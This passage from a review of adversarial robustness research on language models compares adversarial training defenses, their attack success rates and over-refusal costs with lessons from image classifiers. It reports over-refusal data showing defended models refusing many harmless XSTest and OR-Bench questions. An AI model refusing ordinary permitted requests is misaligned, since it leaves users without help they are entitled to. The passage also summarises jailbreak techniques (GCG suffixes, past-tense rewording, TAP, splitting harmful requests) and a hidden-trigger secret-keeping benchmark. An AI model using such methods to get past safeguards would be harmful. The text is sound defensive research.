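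A developer can move along this trade-off after training. CAT and MixAT, like circuit breakers, train only a low-rank adapter, and *MIXAT* multiplied the adapter's weights by different constants. Larger constants lowered the ASR but made the model less useful, and constants above 1 caused heavy over-refusal. For MixAT, values between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness. Any published pair of ASR and usefulness scores is therefore one point that the developer chose on a curve.

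The measured rate of wrong refusals also depends on which harmless questions are asked. The published CAT model answered only 50.8% of XSTest questions, but 97.5% of 40 simple questions phrased like HarmBench requests. R2D2 answered 30% of the same 40. XSTest questions are meant to provoke wrong refusals, so a model that refuses half of them won't refuse half of what ordinary users ask. Standard ability tests can miss wrong refusals altogether. R2D2 scored 80.1% on a set of easy science questions, compared with 81.0% for the undefended model.

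A model's score on questions it was trained on doesn't show how it handles new ones. The circuit-breaker model was trained on XSTest, so its 38.5% refusal rate on OR-Bench is better evidence of over-refusal than its XSTest score.

### What a report on held-out robustness should state

- Which attacks the developer used for training, for choosing settings and for testing, when each was published, and whether anyone designed an attack against the finished defense.
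- What the attacker could see, how many tries each request got, how much those tries differed, and how plain requests did on the same budget.
- The number of successes and requests for each attack, with an interval, and the combined ASR.
- The judge, its threshold, and its error rates on a hand-labeled sample of the defended model's answers, including some that it passed as safe.
- How often the same version of the model answers harmless requests that it never saw in training.
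- Whether any filters were switched on.

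## Which image-classifier lessons hold for language models

Researchers who defend chat models took their main tools, including adversarial training and adaptive attacks, from image classification. The conclusions from image classification less clearly apply to chat models, because a slightly altered photograph is not much like a conversation. They are also hard to check, because most of the evidence on language models comes from experiments that differ in many ways at once.

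Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) avoided much of this problem in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* by applying one procedure to many models. They fine-tuned models from two families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion), to choose between two labels. The tasks included deciding whether an email is spam, whether a film review is positive, and which of two chatbot conversations is less harmful. The main attack used GCG to append 10 tokens that turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Every text has a known label, so the tests need no judge, which places the setup between image classification and jailbreaking.

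### Generating attacks inside the training loop

In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues ran attacks against the current model on 200 examples, added the results to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. They raised the number of GCG steps from 8 to 64 during training, because the models soon resisted attacks of a fixed strength. On several tasks, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and more rounds brought it below 5%. The models also stayed robust against GCG with 128 steps, much as Mądry and colleagues' image network held up against stronger searches.

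Generating fresh attacks doesn't help much if the search for them is weak. When Howe and colleagues trained on random suffixes instead of optimized ones, GCG's success rate against small models fell only from above 95% to just below 75%, and larger models improved even less. Training image classifiers on one-step attacks had the same weakness.

For chat models, the lesson holds best for attacks computed from the model's own weights. Preparing all the attacks in advance roughly doubled *MIXAT*'s combined ASR. Attacks in ordinary language seem to lose their training value more slowly, since a few hundred fixed examples were enough to stop past-tense rewrites on new requests. This may be because, according to Hu and colleagues' theory, some prompts exploit a gap in the training data rather than a quirk of the current weights, so they remain useful for training after the weights change. But a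 fixed set of rephrasings is a poor defense against an attack that keeps searching for new wording, as TAP did against Gemini 2.5.

### How far protection extends beyond the trained attack

Training on one kind of image perturbation gives limited protection against other kinds. Howe and colleagues found a similar limit in language models when they changed only the position of the attacker's tokens. The table shows how Pythia models trained on GCG suffixes did on the spam task.

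| Attack after training | Result |
|---|---|
| BEAST, a weaker suffix attack | Protection carried over at every model size |
| GCG tokens inserted 90% of the way through the text | Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
| GCG tokens at the start of the text | No model size was reliably protected |

The last result is surprising because the attack uses the same algorithm and number of tokens as in training. Attacks at the start of the text take much more compute, so Howe and colleagues ran only one training seed for them, but they found a similar pattern on other tasks. Larger models were better at extending their protection to the slightly unfamiliar attack, but their size didn't protect them from the more unfamiliar one.

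Chat models also tend to remain vulnerable to kinds of attack they weren't trained on. R2D2 and PAP-AT each failed against the kind of attack the other had trained on. However, protection has sometimes extended surprisingly far. Suffix training cut DeepInception's success rate to zero on two models, and Xhonneux and colleagues got strong protection against GCG by training only on embeddings. This may be partly because a chat model can answer every harmful request with the same refusal, while a classifier has to recover the right label for each altered image.

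Training on one attack may or may not protect against another, so developers need to test each case.

### Why adaptive tests matter even more

The lesson about adaptive attacks has carried over most clearly. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues re-tested language-model defenses and got results similar to those Tramèr and colleagues had found for image defenses.

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues predicted in February 2025 that a wave of re-tests like the one for images was unlikely. Because language models cost more to run and the attacks are inefficient, they expected many researchers to lack the money or incentive to check other people's defenses. Nasr and colleagues published their results eight months later, but they could draw on three leading AI companies and a public competition. Few teams can,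 so the prediction may be right about researchers with ordinary budgets.

Testing is also harder for language models. An attack that fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image is one of the warning signs for image defenses, but this check is of little use for text. Attackers already have no such limit there, and automated attacks often fail even on undefended models, so researchers can learn very little from a failed search. The check still works for attacks on embeddings, as experiments by Xhonneux and colleagues showed.

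Chat models have no equivalent of AutoAttack, because the attack that works best varies between models. A low attack success rate on a standard suite is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a chat model than a good AutoAttack score is for an image classifier.

### The cost to ordinary performance

Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network on clean images by about eight points. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved during adversarial training. One plausible reason is that ten strange tokens leave the rest of a text intact, so a model can learn to ignore them without becoming worse at reading ordinary text.

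Refusal training does make chat models less useful in some ways, but standard ability tests mostly don't measure this. Hu and colleagues tested their models on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and ARC-Easy, which has simple science questions. They also measured how often the models complied with XSTest questions. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Training | MMLU | ARC-Easy | XSTest compliance |
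|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | No added defense | 63.8 | 81.5 | 66.0 |
| | CAT | 63.7 | 81.0 | 46.4 |
| | MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 61.2 | 82.7 | 45.6 |
| | DAT | 63.9 | 81.3 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No added defense | 78.9 | 86.2 | 74.8 |
| | CAT | 78.7 | 85.6 | 54.4 |
| | MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 77.8 | 86.2 | 38.8 |
| | DAT | 77.3 | 81.6 | 46.4 |

On Llama 3, DAT left both ability scores almost unchanged but cut XSTest compliance by about 20 points. The model knows as much as before and is less willing to answer. (*MIXAT* found that the undefended Llama 3 answered 98% of XSTest's harmless questions, so the two papers must measure this differently. Comparisons within the table are safer.)

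Adversarial training therefore has a drawback for language models as well as image classifiers, but it is over-refusal rather than lost accuracy. Over-refusal is easier to adjust, because a developer can weight ordinary answers more heavily in training. Hu and colleagues varied this weight and the number of attack steps. Even at settings where the DAT-trained model complied with XSTest questions almost as often as the original model, it resisted diffusion prompts about as well as models trained with earlier methods.

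### Model size and computing power

Image robustness has improved slowly with scale, and Bartoldson and colleagues expect it to level off. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues found that extra computing power yields less improvement in adversarial training than in ordinary training.

Size alone did not reliably protect language models. Before adversarial training, GCG succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model on film reviews and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one about fifty times smaller. When GCG was run on the chat versions of Qwen2.5 with harmful requests, the larger models were consistently more robust. Howe and colleagues, who ran these tests, attribute this to the safety training those models had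 already received.

Model size made a clearer difference once adversarial training began. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computing that they used more overall. Developers would therefore prefer a large model if they were short of attack examples and a small one if they were short of computing power.

Howe and colleagues then asked who gains when both sides spend more. Let $D$ be the computing power that the defender spends on adversarial training, and $A$ the amount an attacker needs per input to reach a 2% success rate. They plotted both on logarithmic scales. A straight line on such a plot means that

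$$A = k D^{s}$$

where $s$ is the slope. The slope was below 1 for every model size. Suppose that it is 0.5. Doubling $D$ then raises $A$ by a factor of $2^{0.5}$, or about 1.4, so an attacker who also doubles their spending comes out ahead. To make the attacker spend twice as much, the defender has to spend four times as much. The slopes were even less favorable to the defender when the attack differed from the one in training.

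This doesn't show whether attacking or defending takes more compute in total, because the defender trains the model once and the attacker spends compute on every input. Larger models also shifted the whole curve in the defender's favor. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it. Howe and colleagues present this only as a possibility, and their data don't support a stronger claim. Their adversarially trained models had at most 11.6 billion parameters, and all of their attacks insert tokens into a text without rewording it. The study therefore can't show whether larger models would also gain an advantage against rephrasing, the attack that suffix-trained chat models handle worst.

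### Where the comparison breaks down

Schwinn and colleagues write the worst case for a model $f$ on an input $x$ as

$$\delta^*(x) = \max_{\tilde{x} \in C(x)} d\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

where $C(x)$ is the set of inputs the attacker may use and $d$ measures how much the output changes. An attack gives a lower limit on $\delta^*$, and a mathematical proof about the model, called a certificate, can give an upper limit. For an image classifier, $C(x)$ might contain every image within 8/255 of the original, and $d$ is 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise. For a chat model, nobody has agreed on either.

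In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain why the set of allowed inputs is hard to define for language models. An attack on an image classifier has to preserve what the image shows, because if the attacker replaces a cat with a dog, "dog" is the correct answer. Researchers guaranteed this by allowing only small perturbations. Real attackers were never bound by that limit, but a classifier that failed within it was clearly not robust, and the shared limit let everyone work on the same problem. A chat model should withhold a harmful answer whatever the prompt is, so an attack has no original meaning to preserve and there is no natural limit on the prompt.

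Without a limit, it is unclear which prompts count as attacks. For example, someone could paste harmful text into the chat and ask the model to repeat it. The output would be harmful, but the attacker would have learned nothing.

Outputs pose a similar problem because harm has no formal definition. In practice, another language model judges whether an answer is harmful, which can make a test circular. Rando and colleagues point out that a defense could filter answers with a model much like the judge and score almost perfectly, even if both models missed the same harmful answers.

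Developers also disagree about what a model should refuse. HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted text, and Schwinn and colleagues note that some models were never trained to refuse them. Such a model gets a worse robustness score because of its developer's policy, even if no attack changes its behavior.

Finally, the search for attacks works much worse on text than on images, because tokens can only be swapped whole. Rando and colleagues describe it as close to random. The search also usually optimizes a proxy for harm, such as the probability that the answer opens with agreement, because harm can't be written as a loss function.

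People still find jailbreaks that these searches miss. Nasr and colleagues argue that image classifiers were unusual because a short program could break their defenses better than any person could. In most of computer security, people design the attacks and use software to help. This difference affects training as well as testing. Mądry and colleagues could run a near-worst-case attack inside the training loop, but no skilled red teamer could supply attacks for thousands of rounds of training.

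### Making the problem smaller

Schwinn and colleagues want some researchers to study smaller problems that they can measure well. They suggest three kinds of test.

The simplest way to score attacks without a judge is to test for a narrow harm that a word search can detect, such as using slurs when instructed to. Another is to score an attack by how well it optimizes its stated target, such as the probability that the model's response opens by agreeing. This makes search methods easy to compare, but it can mislead when comparing defenses. A model with circuit breakers may begin by agreeing and then produce gibberish, which would count as a success even though it doesn't help the attacker.

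The most interesting suggestion is to train a model to keep a key secret unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. Researchers would know that a successful input exists, so they would know that a search that found none had missed it. They could also choose the difficulty by changing the trigger's length. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, guessing a random one-token trigger takes about 16,000 tries on average, and a two-token trigger takes about 512 million. A search that needs far fewer tries must be getting useful information from the model. However, the hidden trigger is a single solution, while a harmful request may have many successful jailbreaks, so a search could fail to find the trigger and still be good at finding jailbreaks.

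Howe and colleagues' study has many of the features that Schwinn and colleagues ask for, including open models, clear labels and a short suffix as the only allowed change. It produced smooth curves over three orders of magnitude in model size, which nobody has done for jailbreaks. But it left out rephrasing, and omissions like this are the usual objection to simplified problems, as Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge. People found by experimenting with real chat models that past-tense and polite requests get through, and the automated attacks of the time had not revealed either weakness. Schwinn and colleagues therefore propose simpler tests to complement realistic ones.

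They also want companies to keep fixed versions of hosted models available to researchers for a guaranteed period. That would help with the more basic problem that nobody can repeat an experiment on a model that has since changed.

### Advantages that image classifiers never had

The same differences also help defenders of chat models somewhat. An image classifier must label guacamole correctly and never give that label to a cat, but a chat model that is unsure about a request can refuse, ask what the user wants, or give a general answer. Some researchers therefore think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks.

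Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. Refusing all of those questions would make the model useless to many honest users. This is a good argument against expecting refusal to stop every misuse, but it is less convincing against the claim that refusal makes the developer's job easier, since splitting up a request takes effort and some knowledge of the subject.

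Defenders can also filter a chat model's answers, whereas an image classifier outputs only a label. Schwinn and colleagues see such filters as an opportunity because they have worked well, while early detectors for image attacks mostly failed.

A company that hosts its model can also watch for accounts that send thousands of near-identical requests, which would make random-variation attacks much harder to carry out. Such monitoring would help less against people who jailbreak a model in a single conversation, as Li and colleagues' red teamers did. Updates to the model or its filters also force attackers to keep finding new methods, whereas a published image defense stays the same while others try to break it.

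Outsiders have trouble telling how much such updates achieve. Schwinn and colleagues give the example of the GCG suffixes of 2023, which researchers optimized on open models and which also worked on commercial ones. Some commercial models resisted those suffixes soon afterward. The developers may have made the models more robust in general or only blocked that attack. Rando and colleagues accept that layered and partly secret defenses protect users, but worry that the secrecy keeps researchers from finding serious weaknesses.

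Rando and colleagues' argument is less bleak than their title. The first version, from February 2025, was called *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, and the version for a 2026 conference has a stronger title. Both titles fit a concern with the worst case, where they think there has been barely any improvement, but they accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average. That average improvement matters a good deal for a hosted service that mainly faces casual misuse, and monitoring and updates can add to it. None of this helps once a developer releases a model's weights, because people who download them can switch off the filters, ignore the updates and search for attacks for as long as they like.
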